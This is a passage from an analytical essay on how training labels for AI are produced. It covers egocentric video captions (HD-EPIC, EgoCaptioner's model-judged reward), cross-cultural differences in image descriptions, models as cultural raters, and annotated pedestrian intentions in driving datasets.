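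Perrett and colleagues report that 81% of their narrations are unique sentences, compared with 22% in Ego4D and 15% in EPIC-KITCHENS. The instructions explain the difference better than self-report does, since the wearers in EPIC-KITCHENS also narrated their own videos and their sentences were the most repetitive of the three. People who only have to give a verb and an object will say "take plate" many times. Asking them to explain how as well brings in details such as the pile the plate came from and the hand that took it, and longer sentences seldom repeat exactly.

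A unique sentence can also be false. A wearer who watches a recording afterwards may give a sensible reason for something they did out of habit, and an onlooker could write thousands of different sentences that are all wrong. Much of the variety also disappears when researchers prepare the data for ordinary classifiers. Perrett and colleagues assigned 1,172 new verbs, including "brew" and "simmer", to classes from an earlier dataset, and added only nine classes. But they published the full narrations, so other researchers can still use the reasons.

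HD-EPIC offers limited evidence on whether outsiders could have worked out the same reasons. It includes multiple-choice questions about what wearers did, how, why and when, with wrong answers taken from elsewhere in the dataset. A sample of people answered 92.5% correctly, compared with 43.0% for the best model tested. People can evidently recognise a wearer's account of an action among five options, at least in a kitchen. Writing that account without options is harder, and the 92.5% is an average that doesn't separate questions about reasons from the rest.

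The wearers' glasses also tracked their eyes. When the researchers could measure it, wearers looked at an object before picking it up 94.8% of the time, on average four seconds before. Eye tracking gives evidence of attention that doesn't depend on anyone's description, and it can reveal a plan before the hands move. But it doesn't show what the wearer noticed about the object or wanted it for.

### EgoCaptioner's two machine labellers

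Human annotators spent more than 250,000 hours labelling Ego4D, about 68 hours for each hour of video. *EgoCaptioner* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) instead used models to describe 21,753 clips from eight sources. About a third of the clips came from Ego4D, so footage that human annotators had already narrated now has machine descriptions too.

Gemini first wrote an overview of each video. Seed then divided the video into events, labelled each event with one or more of four types, and outlined its steps. Gemini expanded the outline into timed descriptions, which had to include different details for different types of event. Seed then checked these descriptions against the video and corrected them.

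| Type of event | Share of events | What the description should cover |
|---|---|---|
| Object handling | 70.3% | what each hand does, how the object changes and where it ends up |
| Locomotion | 31.5% | the way of travelling, the direction and the landmarks passed |
| Social interaction | 6.9% | who takes part, who responds to whom, and gestures that clarify intent |
| Visual attention | 32.0% | what the wearer looks at and how attention shifts |

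The shares add up to more than 100% because an event can have several types. The list covers much more than handling objects, the focus of many earlier captioning systems. But a wearer's silent prayer with closed eyes fits none of the four types well, so Seed would have to label it with the nearest type or leave it out.

EgoCaptioner's instructions called for steps that were finer than the whole event but coarser than "raising a hand". During later training, a model also penalised descriptions that mentioned hands touching or gripping an object but not what the wearer was doing to it. EgoCaptioner's designers, unlike AVA's, wanted the action that the movements add up to, which is more useful to a reader and requires more interpretation.

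Both labellers wrote "I" for the camera wearer, so the captions read like self-reports, although the wearers did not write them. The instructions also told Gemini to end each overview with the wearer's overall activity "and its purpose", and elsewhere asked for purposes that the video supports. In one of the trained model's captions, the wearer reaches towards a woman's face, "signaling that I want the glasses" she has on. She hands them over, so the interpretation is plausible. In HD-EPIC, though, such a sentence would have come from the wearer.

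The captioning procedure can change what the wearer is recorded as doing. When Gemini captioned a six-second clip from the training data in a single pass, it described the wearer folding a shipping label and tearing it in half. The full procedure produced a caption in which the wearer peeled off the backing. Tang and colleagues treat the second caption as correct, and models trained on captions from the full procedure did better on all five tests in their comparison, so the full procedure is clearly an improvement. But the wearer, who could easily have said what happened, contributed to neither caption.

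### One model as reference and judge

EgoCaptioner itself is a smaller model, based on the open model Qwen3.5-9B. It first learned to imitate 50,000 examples built from the machine-written captions. Tang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several attempts and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. For captions with timed steps, the score is

R = 0.6 R_fact + 0.2 R_time + 0.2 R_style.

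To calculate R_fact, a program uses a language model to break the new caption and the reference caption into short factual statements. Gemini then judges each statement against the other caption. A statement gets 1 if the other caption fully supports it, 0.4 if the main point matches but details are missing, and 0 if the other caption contradicts it or doesn't mention it. Precision p is the average for the new caption's statements, and recall r is the average for the reference's statements. They combine as

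R_fact = 2pr / (p + r).

For nearly all statements, Gemini compares the caption with the reference text, without using the video. It therefore treats errors in the reference as facts, and a caption that corrects one loses points.

In an invented example, a shopkeeper touches her doorstep and then her forehead as a mark of respect before opening for the day. The reference caption contains ten statements, two of which mistake the gesture for wiping dust from the step. A new caption that repeats all ten gets R_fact = 1. Another caption agrees on eight and describes the gesture correctly in the other two, so p = r = 0.8 and R_fact = 0.8. If both have perfect scores for time and style, the caption that repeats the mistake totals 1.00 and the one that corrects it totals 0.88.

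Training magnifies this small gap because it uses each caption's score relative to the others for the same video. EgoCaptioner produces eight captions at a time, and the program subtracts their mean score from each score and divides by their standard deviation. If four captions repeat the error and four correct it, the mean is 0.94 and the standard deviation is 0.06. The wrong captions then get about +1 and the right ones about −1, so training pushes the model towards captions about the dust and away from captions about the greeting.

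R_time also penalises captions that divide an event differently from the reference. The program pairs steps in the new caption one-to-one with steps in the reference and measures each pair's overlap as a share of the time the two steps jointly cover. It adds up these shares and divides by the number of steps in whichever caption has more. If the reference treats a minute of stirring as one step and the new caption splits it into two equal halves, only one half can be paired. Its overlap is 0.5, and dividing by two steps gives 0.25, even though the new caption covers the whole minute. Such a reward has to treat one of Barker and Wright's levels of description as correct.

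R_style is the share of steps that two further model judges do not flag for describing hand movements without a clear action or for repeating background.

Gemini's double role is only part of the problem, because a human judge who saw only the two captions would also have to mark the correct account of the doorstep as unsupported. Using the same model twice adds to the problem mainly in borderline cases, such as whether "touch" and "wipe" mean the same thing, because the judge is likely to share the reference's assumptions. Seed's check provides some protection because another company developed Seed and the check covers the full video. But two models can easily make the same mistake, especially about a custom that is rare in their training data.

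Tang and colleagues added two safeguards that use more than the reference caption. One covers "key moments", such as a door opening or an object falling. If a caption reports a moment that the reference lacks, a model checks frames from the video, and the caption can earn full credit. This safeguard covers only four kinds of event: a change in an object's state, a change in the camera's movement, a change in the people or places around the wearer, and a mishap. If the new caption reported the shopkeeper's gesture as a key moment, that would probably count as an error, because the gesture is none of these.

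The other safeguard uses measurements of movement. Two of the eight sources recorded the wearer's body position, and a program turned those records into statements such as "I move forward" or "I look down". Under the instructions, these measurements take precedence over a conflicting caption for movements of the body and camera. A third source has only a camera path that software estimated from the video, which makes it less independent. The three sources supply 6,855 of the 21,753 clips. Such data could show that the shopkeeper bent down, but not whether she was cleaning or showing respect.

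The paper describes no human check of the training captions. It uses human labels in testing, where one benchmark compares the model's steps with timelines that people made for household activities. EgoCaptioner's timeline agreed with theirs for 75.5% of the time, compared with 52.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 79.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The ranking is approximate because the models received different instructions and another model decided which descriptions matched. Still, EgoCaptioner did much better than Gemini, which wrote most of its training captions, and this is evidence that it did not merely copy Gemini's mistakes. The benchmark provides little evidence about less familiar activities, and the test took place too late to correct the captions used in training.

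### Indian workers' recordings for robots

Robot developers want millions of hours of first-person video, and India has become an important place to record it. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (October 2026) described Shoba Kirubakaran, who packs aprons at a textile factory in the southern city of Karur for $90 a month. She had been told to wear a camera three times, and she learned from the reporters that the recordings were meant to train robots to do her job.

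Other wearers know what the recordings are for and are paid to make them. *The Indian workers training AI robots to take their jobs*, a story from the news agency AFP in Hürriyet Daily News, describes a housewife in Chennai who films herself slicing mangoes for 250 rupees an hour, just over two dollars. She sends the videos to Objectways, a data company that also supplied cameras to workers at a factory in Karur. The company's app warns "hands not detected" when she films badly, so the requirement that a good recording show hands is already built into the software. *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them*, by Kava and Sigamany, reports that the American staffing company Instawork pays market vendors in Bengaluru to wear cameras at work.

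Objectways' clients order footage of particular tasks, such as folding clothes or making sandwiches, and its workers perform them in furnished rooms built for filming. The order can then serve as the label, because the worker is acting out a category the client chose before filming. In the factory recordings, Kirubakaran was doing her usual work, so someone else has to decide afterwards where one action ends and what to call it.

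The workers' nationality is therefore a poor guide to whose view of housework the data contains. According to NPR, most clients who want recordings of chores are in the United States, and Objectways' mock home in Karur looks like a three-bedroom house furnished by Ikea. The company also pays Americans to film themselves, partly because a robot that learned its grip from the steel plates common in India might crush a ceramic one. American recordings solve that problem but don't determine who describes the actions in either country.

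AFP's story covers the filming but not the labelling. EgoCaptioner is a well-documented example of how developers can label similar material, since its training data includes first-person recordings released by the companies Lightwheel and Reka AI. Tang and colleagues do not say where the people who wore the cameras lived, so their paper is not evidence that Gemini has labelled the Karur recordings. It does show that a company can now caption such footage in detail without consulting the wearers or hiring annotators.

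A robot may learn some movements directly from the video, whatever the caption. But Tang and colleagues note that robot developers also use timed captions to select training data. If a caption describes a worker as tearing a label when she was peeling it, developers searching for peeling will miss the clip, and a search for tearing will give them the wrong movement.

Asking every worker to narrate would be expensive. Each HD-EPIC participant spent about 50 hours producing an average of 4.6 hours of video, though the 50 hours included recording and logging ingredients as well as narrating. A company could instead ask a small sample of workers what they were doing and why, and compare their answers with the machine's captions, but it would first have to tell them what the cameras were for.

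## How people of different cultures describe the same picture

Someone wearing a camera and an onlooker describe an action differently partly because the wearer knows more about it. Two onlookers looking at the same picture may also describe it differently, because they notice different things or think different things are worth mentioning. Psychologists looked for such differences between countries, most famously in an experiment with cartoon fish, well before engineers collected captions to train models.

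### Fish, rocks and grammar

In 2001, the psychologists Takahiko Masuda and Richard Nisbett reported an experiment in which Japanese and American students watched 20-second animations of underwater scenes. Each scene had a prominent main fish and smaller fish, bubbles, shells and rocks. The students described what they had seen, then looked at new pictures and judged whether the things in them had appeared in the animations. Some of these pictures kept the original background, and others had a new or plain one.

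Tajima and Duffield (2010), in *Japanese Versus Chinese Differences in Picture Description and Recall*, summarise Masuda and Nisbett's results before disputing the interpretation. The Japanese students made about 50% more statements about the background than the Americans, and around 70% more about inert objects. The Americans began with the main fish, while the Japanese often began with the setting, such as a pond. Changing the background made it harder for the Japanese to recognise the fish, but they were better than the Americans at recognising parts of the original background. Masuda and Nisbett concluded that East Asians attend to the whole scene and Westerners to the main object, and traced this to social traditions going back to ancient China and Greece.

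The difference has held up in later experiments, though not under all conditions. Senzaki, Masuda and Ishii (2014) made the main fish more conspicuous and compared Canadians with Japanese. The two groups attended to the scenes in much the same way when they only watched, but differed when they had to tell a story about what they saw. Caption writers have to describe what they see, so the difference is likely to affect their work. Berger and Ponti (2024), in *Cross-Lingual and Cross-Cultural Variation in Image Descriptions*, cite a follow-up in which adults differed more than children, as one would expect if people learn the habit.

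The explanation for these differences is much less certain. *Dimensions of Holistic Thinking* also found differences between cultures, but they were mostly unrelated to the usual measures of how individualistic or group-minded people are. The differences disappeared when the experimenters got both groups to think in the same style.

Tajima and Duffield suspect that grammar explains why Japanese speakers tend to describe the setting first. A Japanese sentence ends with its main verb, so speakers who mention the setting normally do so before the verb. Mentioning the pond first is therefore poor evidence that the pond caught someone's attention. To separate grammar from culture, Tajima and Duffield added Chinese speakers, whose grammar lies between Japanese and English and places verbs much as English does. If East Asians shared a way of seeing, the Chinese participants should have resembled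 the Japanese, but the Japanese mentioned more background, mentioned it earlier and remembered it better than either of the other groups. The published version, *Linguistic versus cultural relativity* (2012), concludes that sentence structure explains the gap between Japanese and English speakers. Luo's *Beyond East and West* reports a similar split among 90 people who described one figure acting on another. Chinese speakers did not differ significantly from English speakers, and both differed sharply from Japanese speakers.

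These results count against the idea of a single East Asian style, but they do not establish that grammar is responsible, because China and Japan differ in much besides grammar. Grammar easily accounts for the order in which people mention things. It accounts for what they remember only if years of speaking a language also train people to notice what its grammar requires them to say. There is some evidence for this. Kirjavainen, Kite and Piasecki (2020) found that English speakers, who must mark nouns as singular or plural, remembered the number of things in photographs better than Japanese speakers did. However, Imai, Kanero and Masuda (2015) cite work in which speakers of different languages differed much more when naming things than when sorting them without words.

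Whichever explanation is right, captions from one country will contain less about the rocks. If the cause is culture, a project could remedy this by recruiting people in several countries and having them all write in English, but if it is grammar, they would have to write in their own languages.

### Dutch, German and American captions

*Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen, 2017) compares captions of 1,014 Flickr photographs, the kind of images used to train models. Online workers had written five captions per photograph in each of three languages, following the same basic instructions.

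In all three languages, workers wrote things nobody could know from the picture. They often assumed that a woman with an infant was the mother, and American, Dutch and German workers all described one older woman as a grandmother. One German worker described two airline stewards in trouser suits as lesbians. Workers in all three languages also mentioned ethnicity mainly when the person was not white. Dutch and German workers called someone white only to contrast that person with someone else in the picture, and the English captions contained just five exceptions.

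Van Miltenburg and colleagues suggest that people leave out whatever they consider normal, and most people in all three countries are white. Earlier reports from Asia fit this explanation. English-speaking annotators described a woman taking a photograph as "Asian", while Chinese annotators called her "middle-aged". Japanese workers described so many Western photographs as "foreign" or "overseas" that the researchers rewrote the guidelines to forbid such words. The resulting captions looked more neutral only because the ban removed evidence of who wrote them.

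When the three groups' descriptions differed, it was usually because some workers knew things that others didn't. One photograph shows the back of a street organ in a Dutch shopping street. All five Dutch workers and two Germans recognised it, while the Americans wrote about a "yellow truck" or a "strange looking wood trailer". Three of the five Americans described a man in a Denver Broncos shirt as "tailgating", or picnicking in a stadium car park, for which Dutch and German have no word. Translation cannot fix these differences, so a Dutch model trained on translated American captions would learn to call a street organ an unusual vehicle.

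The comparison cannot show how common such cases are, because van Miltenburg and colleagues picked the examples after looking through the whole set. They also describe their explanations as untested. Recruitment limits the comparison too. They selected Dutch workers by location, not native language, and rejected 60 contributors for poor work, some of whom had apparently pasted in machine translations. The remaining 72 people wrote all the Dutch captions. The task may also partly explain the shared habits, since workers who have to write a sentence about a dull picture will look for something to say, and a person's ethnicity is an easy choice.

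### What speakers of 31 languages mention

Berger and Ponti used counts rather than chosen examples. They took Crossmodal-3600, a set of 3,600 photographs from many parts of the world with captions in 36 languages, and kept the 31 languages that Google's translation software handles well. After translating the captions into English, they matched the nouns to entries in WordNet, the dictionary that ImageNet's categories come from, and grouped them under 25 broad headings such as "clothing" and "mountain". They also checked by hand which of these 25 kinds of thing each photograph showed, so that a caption counted as omitting something only if it was in the photograph.

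Saliency here is the share of a picture's captions in one language that mention a given thing. For a photograph of Balinese dancers, both Indonesian captions mentioned a dancer but one of the three Dutch captions did, so the saliency of "dancer" was 1 in Indonesian and 1/3 in Dutch.

Speakers of all the languages agreed on much of what to mention. Averaged over the pictures that contained them, animals had a saliency of 0.69, food 0.67 and people 0.66, while jewellery had 0.07. The saliency of the sky varied most between languages, followed by plants and mountains, which is roughly what we would expect from the fish experiment. Speakers were slightly more likely to mention the same things if their languages were related or came from neighbouring regions. The correlation with geographical distance was 0.34 and with family relationship 0.26, so each accounts for about a tenth of the variation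 or less. Neighbours share a climate and trade as well as a culture, so even these small figures overstate culture's effect.

Only two annotators per language wrote the Crossmodal captions, so a difference between two languages could easily come from the individual habits of four people. Berger and Ponti therefore compared English with Japanese using a larger collection of about 120,000 photographs, with around five captions per photograph in each language. About 2,100 people wrote the Japanese captions. The table gives the largest significant differences.

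| More often in Japanese captions | Ratio | More often in English captions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| clothing | 2.09 | writing implements | 2.06 |
| body parts | 1.51 | kitchen utensils | 1.43 |
| mountains | 1.42 | buildings | 1.42 |
| bags | 1.18 | furniture | 1.39 |

Japanese writers mentioned mountains more often, but English writers mentioned more buildings and furniture, which are also often part of the background. This differs from the pattern in the fish experiment.

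The instructions also differed. Only the English writers had to leave out "unimportant details", which could easily include a shirt. In Crossmodal, where everyone had the same instructions, the Japanese captions mentioned clothing 3.78 times as often as the English ones. The difference over clothing is probably real, because the large collection has enough people and Crossmodal, though small, has matching instructions. But shirts were the only clothing mentioned significantly more often in Japanese in both collections, and nobody has tested why.

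Some apparent differences between observers come from the places they photograph. In all 31 languages, including English, people mentioned more things in photographs from Japan than in photographs from English-speaking countries. An earlier experiment suggested that Japanese surroundings contain more to look at. A dataset of Japanese pictures with Japanese captions would mix this effect with any habits of the caption writers.

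### What workers mention about a face

Differences between photographs matter less in *How Do We Talk About Other People?* (Otterbacher, Barlas and colleagues, 2019), which used 597 portraits of people with neutral expressions, in the same grey T-shirt, against a white background. Workers in India and the United States gave each portrait ten English words or short phrases "that best describe the image content". The people shown had reported their own race and gender. The table gives the share of descriptions with at least one word about race, ethnicity, nationality or religion.

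| Person shown | Workers in India | Workers in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Asian woman | 62% | 62% |
| Asian man | 51% | 58% |
| Black man | 44% | 42% |
| Black woman | 35% | 40% |
| Latina woman | 29% | 39% |
| Latino man | 31% | 31% |
| White man | 29% | 39% |
| White woman | 30% | 28% |

Otterbacher and colleagues conclude that workers treat white people as the default, as van Miltenburg and colleagues had found. The results from India count against the idea that the default is simply the local majority, because few people in India are white. Workers there may have imagined they were writing for American clients, or may have learned the convention from English-language media. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

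Workers also mentioned gender and age less often for Asian women than for most other groups, perhaps because labels about ethnicity took their place. Race tended to come early in the list of ten words, while guesses about character and mood came late. A project that asks for three words instead of ten would therefore collect fewer guesses about character but keep most of the labels about race.

The Indian and American workers all described the same faces in English, so neither translation nor differing instructions can explain the gaps between their descriptions. Those gaps were fairly small. The odds of mentioning emotion were 1.54 times as high for American workers as for Indian workers, and the odds of mentioning race were 1.16 times as high. The person in the picture usually affected the description more than the worker's country did. Parrish and colleagues also held the language constant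 and found that country mattered little. Both studies may understate cultural differences, because people from different countries who do paid online tasks in English are probably more alike than people from those countries in general. Even so, the studies suggest that a project will not get very different descriptions just by hiring English speakers in another country.

Within one country, descriptions sometimes varied with the worker's gender. White American men used at least one word about character, mood or attractiveness in 82% of their descriptions of white women, compared with 48% of their descriptions of white men. White American women showed no comparable difference. The men's figures come from only 286 descriptions.

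### From captions to models

If captions in different languages mention different things, a model trained on them should too. Ye, Santy and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Semantic and Expressive Variation in Image Captions Across Languages*, using seven of the Crossmodal languages. They translated every caption into English with GPT-4, so that any remaining differences would be in the content, and used software to list the objects, attributes and relations in each. On average, sets of captions drawn from three languages contained 46% more objects (4.35 against 2.98), 66% more relations and 67% more attributes than sets in one language.

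These gains are too large to attribute to language alone. With two annotators per language, a one-language set reflects the habits of at most two people, while a three-language set always reflects those of three. A smaller study by the same team is more convincing because it had more annotators. Ten Americans and ten Japanese described 30 photographs, and combining English and Japanese captions yielded 8.4% more objects than combining English captions with each other. The Japanese captions included more of the background, such as the town behind two model boats.

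To see what a model would learn, Ye and colleagues fine-tuned copies of an existing captioning model, each on captions of the same 1,800 photographs from a different language. All the copies learned from English translations and wrote in English. The researchers then scored each copy's captions of 1,800 new photographs from 0 to 1 by how much their content overlapped with each language's captions. With captions written by Google's commercial software, the copy trained on Japanese scored 0.266 against the Japanese captions and 0.212 against the English ones, while the copy trained on English scored 0.229 against the Japanese captions and 0.271 against the English ones. With human captions, the copy trained on a language best matched that language's captions for six of the seven languages, all except Chinese. Its margin over the next-best copy ranged from 0.005 for Japanese to 0.072 for English.

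The models had evidently learned what to mention as well as how to phrase it. A classifier could barely tell which language a translated caption had come from (16.4% correct, with 14.3% expected by chance), so traces of translation are unlikely to explain the results. But the human test again depends on two annotators per language, and the models may have learned those people's habits. (Ye and colleagues also report a third test, on captions from the model LLaVA, but its table repeats the figures from the test on Google's captions exactly, so it cannot count as further evidence.)

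Picture captions are not the only way in which a viewpoint reaches a model. Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *See It from My Perspective*, looked at the text that a language model reads before anyone connects it to pictures. They measured Western bias as a ratio:

bias = score on Western examples / score on East Asian examples

A ratio of 1 means no bias, and 2 means the model does twice as well on the Western examples. More than 90% of the tests on existing models gave a ratio above 1.

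To find the source, the team built their own models from two language models of the same size, Llama 2 and Baichuan 2. Each had learned from two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly English for Llama 2 and a balance of English and Chinese for Baichuan 2. The researchers connected both to the same image-recognition model and trained them on the same pictures. One test used paintings for which English and Chinese speakers had named the emotion they felt. It included only paintings that most of one group found pleasant and most of the other found unpleasant. With questions in Chinese, the ratio was 2.47 for the model based on Llama 2 and 1.23 for the one based on Baichuan 2. With questions in English, it was 3.45 and 2.71. The text the language models had learned from, which came without pictures, changed which group's feelings the finished models predicted.

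Adding Chinese captions in the later training on pictures was no substitute. It made no consistent difference on questions with factual answers. On the paintings, it raised the Baichuan-based model's ratio for English questions from 2.71 to 5.50, because the model now associated each language more closely with its speakers' reactions.

But those Chinese captions were machine translations of English ones. *A Multimodal Recaptioning Framework to Account for Perceptual Diversity Across Languages* (2025) notes that such text keeps an English bias, so the experiment does not show what effect captions by Chinese writers would have had. The two language models also came from different companies and may differ in ways other than language. Ananthram and colleagues acknowledge that language and country are rough stand-ins for culture. Their results are good evidence that the language of the training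 text matters, but weaker evidence about how much of that effect is cultural.

### Models as judges of American and Chinese scenes

Developers increasingly use models to rate pictures and text, as when Tang and colleagues had Gemini score EgoCaptioner's captions. In *Jury Duty*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked whose taste such ratings reflect. They paired each of 626 AI-generated pictures of food, clothing and buildings, half American and half Chinese, with a question that people in the two countries might answer differently. For example, a convenience-store meal suggests poor quality to many Americans but fresh, reliable food to many Chinese people. Five American and five Chinese annotators answered the questions on a scale from 1 to 5.

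Annotators within each group were fairly consistent, but the correlation between the two groups' average ratings was −0.12. The groups agreed about which culture a picture showed. Their disagreement was instead about how good or suitable the thing was. Lee and colleagues chose many items because they expected people to disagree about them, so this correlation does not measure how far Americans and Chinese disagree in general. All ten annotators also knew both cultures well, which probably reduced the disagreement.

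Lee and colleagues had six models rate the pictures, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and three from Chinese companies. On the Chinese pictures, the models' ratings differed from the Americans' by 1.83 points on average and from the Chinese annotators' by 0.94. On the American pictures, the models were slightly closer to the Americans (a difference of 0.87 points, compared with 1.10 for the Chinese annotators). The country of the company that made the model mattered little, by about 0.1 points.

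Much of the models' lean towards Chinese judgments, which is surprising given Ananthram and colleagues' findings, comes from leniency. The models gave a 1 or 2 in only 6 to 16% of cases. Suppose Americans rate a dish 2, Chinese annotators rate it 4, and a model gives nearly everything 3.5. The model's rating is then 1.5 points from the Americans' and 0.5 from the Chinese annotators', even though it doesn't rate Chinese food higher than other food. If the Americans were the more generous group, the same leniency would look like a bias towards American judgments.

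Lee and colleagues argue that the models have a cultural lean that leniency does not explain, because telling them to answer as Americans did not remove it. That is possible, but the models were still lenient when given this instruction. Even the most effective version produced a 1 or 2 in only 22 to 27% of cases where the Americans had rated an item that low. Showing the models five rated examples did not help either, and moved their ratings of Chinese pictures further from the Americans'.

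Their practical advice is sounder than their diagnosis. They recommend reporting a judge's agreement with each group of people separately, because a single figure for "agreement with humans" depends on which humans the researchers asked.

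## What a pedestrian sees and intends, and what a face is said to feel

Developers of self-driving cars ask annotators whether a stranger at the kerb has noticed the car and whether she wants to cross. This is harder than rating whether a dish is appetising, because annotators can report their own reaction to a dish, but only the stranger knows what she has noticed and wants, and nobody asks her.

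Many of these labels come from two datasets from York University in Toronto, JAAD (Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving, 2016) and PIE (Pedestrian Intention Estimation, 2019). *TrajFusionNet+* (2026), which presents a new model for predicting which pedestrians will cross, still describes them as the most popular datasets for the task.

### From a turned head to attention

*Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving (JAAD)* (Kotseruba, Rasouli and Tsotsos, 2016) describes a dataset of 346 clips, each 5 to 15 seconds long, cut from about 240 hours of driving footage. Annotators used event-logging software to mark what pedestrians and drivers did, choosing from a fixed list of behaviours such as crossing, looking and slowing down.

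*Are They Going to Cross?* (Rasouli, Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2017) defines "attention" as the way a pedestrian becomes aware of the approaching vehicle. Attention that lasts more than a second is labelled "looking", and anything shorter is "glancing". An annotator can time a turn of the head, but has to assume that the pedestrian became aware of the car. The paper doesn't report how many annotators there were or how often they agreed.

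Varytimidis, Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues trained models on JAAD for *Action and intention recognition of pedestrians in urban traffic* (2018). They explain that the looking tag refers to head orientation, but their table of labels describes it as "Pedestrian's awareness". A woman can face a car without noticing it because she is thinking about her phone call, and she can hear one without turning round. AVA's "watch" and "listen to" labels involve the same kind of guess, but a car may act on the guess about a pedestrian. A program that infers people's values from their behaviour could also mistake her stepping out for a choice to run the risk if it wrongly treats her as having seen the car.

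*Agreeing To Cross* (Rasouli, Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2017) treats looking as a message to the driver. It reports that pedestrians communicate their intention to cross through some form of attention in more than 90% of cases. But this count includes every look at the traffic, and some of these people may only have been checking for a gap. The streets are also less varied than the usual description, "North America and Europe", implies. The paper lists 276 of the 346 clips as coming from Kremenchuk, Ukraine.

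Models can reproduce labels of whether a pedestrian is looking without seeing the pedestrian's eyes clearly. Belkada, Bertoni and colleagues (2021), in *Do Pedestrians Pay Attention?*, note that pupils are often impossible to make out at driving distances. Their model used only the estimated positions of points on the body, and it reached an average precision of 85.9% on JAAD's looking labels, compared with 75.4% for an older model that used a picture of the head. The older model may have been weaker for other reasons, but a label that posture predicts this well is at best indirect evidence of eye contact.

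Belkada and colleagues also built a dataset, LOOK, from 13,048 images taken in four cities on three continents. Four online workers labelled each person as looking at the camera, looking elsewhere, or impossible to classify, and the team kept a label only if at least three workers agreed. This rule removes careless answers but also doubtful cases, so the model's 96.2% on LOOK applies to people whose gaze was easy to agree on. A car will also meet people whose gaze is harder to judge. The team also released a labelling tool that offers a first guess from a model trained on JAAD and PIE. Anyone who uses it to extend the dataset will start from guesses based on the older labels, and annotators tend to accept such guesses.

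### Asking onlookers what a pedestrian wants

In *PIE*, Rasouli, Kotseruba and colleagues (2019) distinguish intention from action more carefully, defining intention as a state of mind that nobody can observe but that people can infer from behaviour. They point out that learning people's true intentions would require interviewing them in the street, but they asked onlookers instead.

The team cut a clip for each of 1,842 pedestrians filmed in downtown Toronto. Each clip showed about three seconds of movement and stopped before the pedestrian crossed or let the car pass. The first and last frames froze for four seconds each while a red arrow pointed to the pedestrian. Participants then answered "Does this pedestrian want to cross the street?" on a five-point scale from a definite no to a definite yes. Five people watched every clip in a laboratory, and online workers gave ten more answers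 per clip. Over 700 people gave 27,630 answers.

To measure agreement, Rasouli and colleagues used the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when ratings differ mainly because the clips differ and not because the raters do. It was 0.97 in the laboratory and 0.93 online. These figures describe the average of five or ten ratings, which is much steadier than any one person's answer. A standard formula converts the reliability of an average of k ratings, r_k, into that of a single rating:

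r_1 = r_k / (k − (k − 1) r_k)

For the laboratory group this gives 0.97 / (5 − 4 × 0.97) = 0.87, and for the online workers 0.93 / (10 − 9 × 0.93) = 0.57. One online worker's answer is therefore a fairly rough guide to what the others would say. The averages are reliable, though, and the two groups' averages correlated at 0.90. Raters had the most trouble with people who were looking at a phone or standing near a bus stop, where someone waiting for a bus looks much like someone waiting to cross.

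The team turned the average answer m into a training target by rescaling it to run from 0 to 1 and rounding:

target = round((m − 1) / 4)

If 14 of the 15 raters answer "not sure" (3) and one answers "definitely yes" (5), the average is 3.13, which rescales to 0.53 and rounds to 1. The model then learns the same thing from this clip as from one where all 15 answered "definitely yes". PIE also includes the unrounded score, so other researchers can preserve the raters' uncertainty.

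The resulting model agreed with the rounded labels 79% of the time. Onlookers judged that about 77% of the pedestrians wanted to cross, so if the test clips had the same mix, a program that always answered "yes" would have done nearly as well.

### The pedestrian's intention or the onlooker's expectation

High agreement between onlookers does not show that they were right. Of the pedestrians they thought wanted to cross, 512 crossed in front of the car and 898 did not. Only two people crossed after onlookers had judged that they did not want to. Rasouli and colleagues find this reassuring, and it is good evidence that onlookers seldom miss someone who is about to cross. But onlookers who said "yes" about everyone near the kerb would miss nobody either. To test whether onlookers can judge intentions, we would need to know what the 898 who did not cross wanted, and there is no record of that.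 Some were surely waiting for the car to pass, and others may never have meant to cross.

*Can Reasons Help Improve Pedestrian Intent Estimation?* (2024) adds written reasons to PIE, for example that a pedestrian is giving way to the car. These could help a driver or an engineer understand a prediction. However, the pedestrians in the videos did not supply the reasons, so both the intention and the reason for it are guesses.

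Other researchers avoid the problem by using "intention" to mean what the pedestrian went on to do. *Pedestrian Intention Prediction via Vision-Language Foundation Models* (2025) labels intention as "Crossing" or "Not Crossing". Under that definition, the 898 pedestrians in PIE who were labelled as intending to cross but didn't, nearly half the dataset, would change from yes to no. Two models that both predict "intention" may therefore be predicting different things.

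Anyone can check an outcome label against the video, and a car mainly needs to know where people will be. Outcome labels also avoid guesses about what a pedestrian wants. But whether someone crosses depends partly on the drivers, so these labels still record local driving habits. A woman who wants to cross but waits because the traffic won't stop is labeled "no", though she would be labeled "yes" in a city where drivers yield.

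Onlookers' answers depend on local habits too. For PIE, the team accepted online workers only from Canada and the United States, to ensure they knew the rules of the road and to "reduce any cultural bias". This probably made the answers more consistent, but it also means the labels record what North Americans expect of a person at a Toronto kerb. Those expectations are a sensible target for a car in Toronto, perhaps the best available, since local drivers rely on them too, but they are a poorer target for a car in Hyderabad.

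*Pedestrian Intention and Trajectory Prediction in Unstructured Traffic Using IDD-PeD* (Bokkasam, Gangisetty and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of about 5,000 pedestrians in a dense South Asian city, often on roads with no signals or crosswalks. People there pause, change speed and turn back after starting to cross, and drivers seldom yield. In one example, a pedestrian steps out, hesitates and lets the car go by, while in a similar scene from the PIE dataset, the car gives way and the pedestrian crosses.

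They compared eight prediction methods by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random person who crosses above a random person who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5. The best result was 0.86 on PIE and 0.82 on JAAD, but 0.71 on the new data. One of the two methods that led on PIE fell from 0.86 to 0.61 on the new data. The new videos also include night scenes and heavier traffic, so customs explain only part of the drop, and the figures don't show how large a part. The study also compared datasets rather than raters. Testing the onlookers directly would mean showing the same clips to people in Toronto and Hyderabad and asking both groups who wants to cross.

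### The crash in Tempe

Assumptions about how people cross roads can also enter a car's software without any annotator. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software had done.

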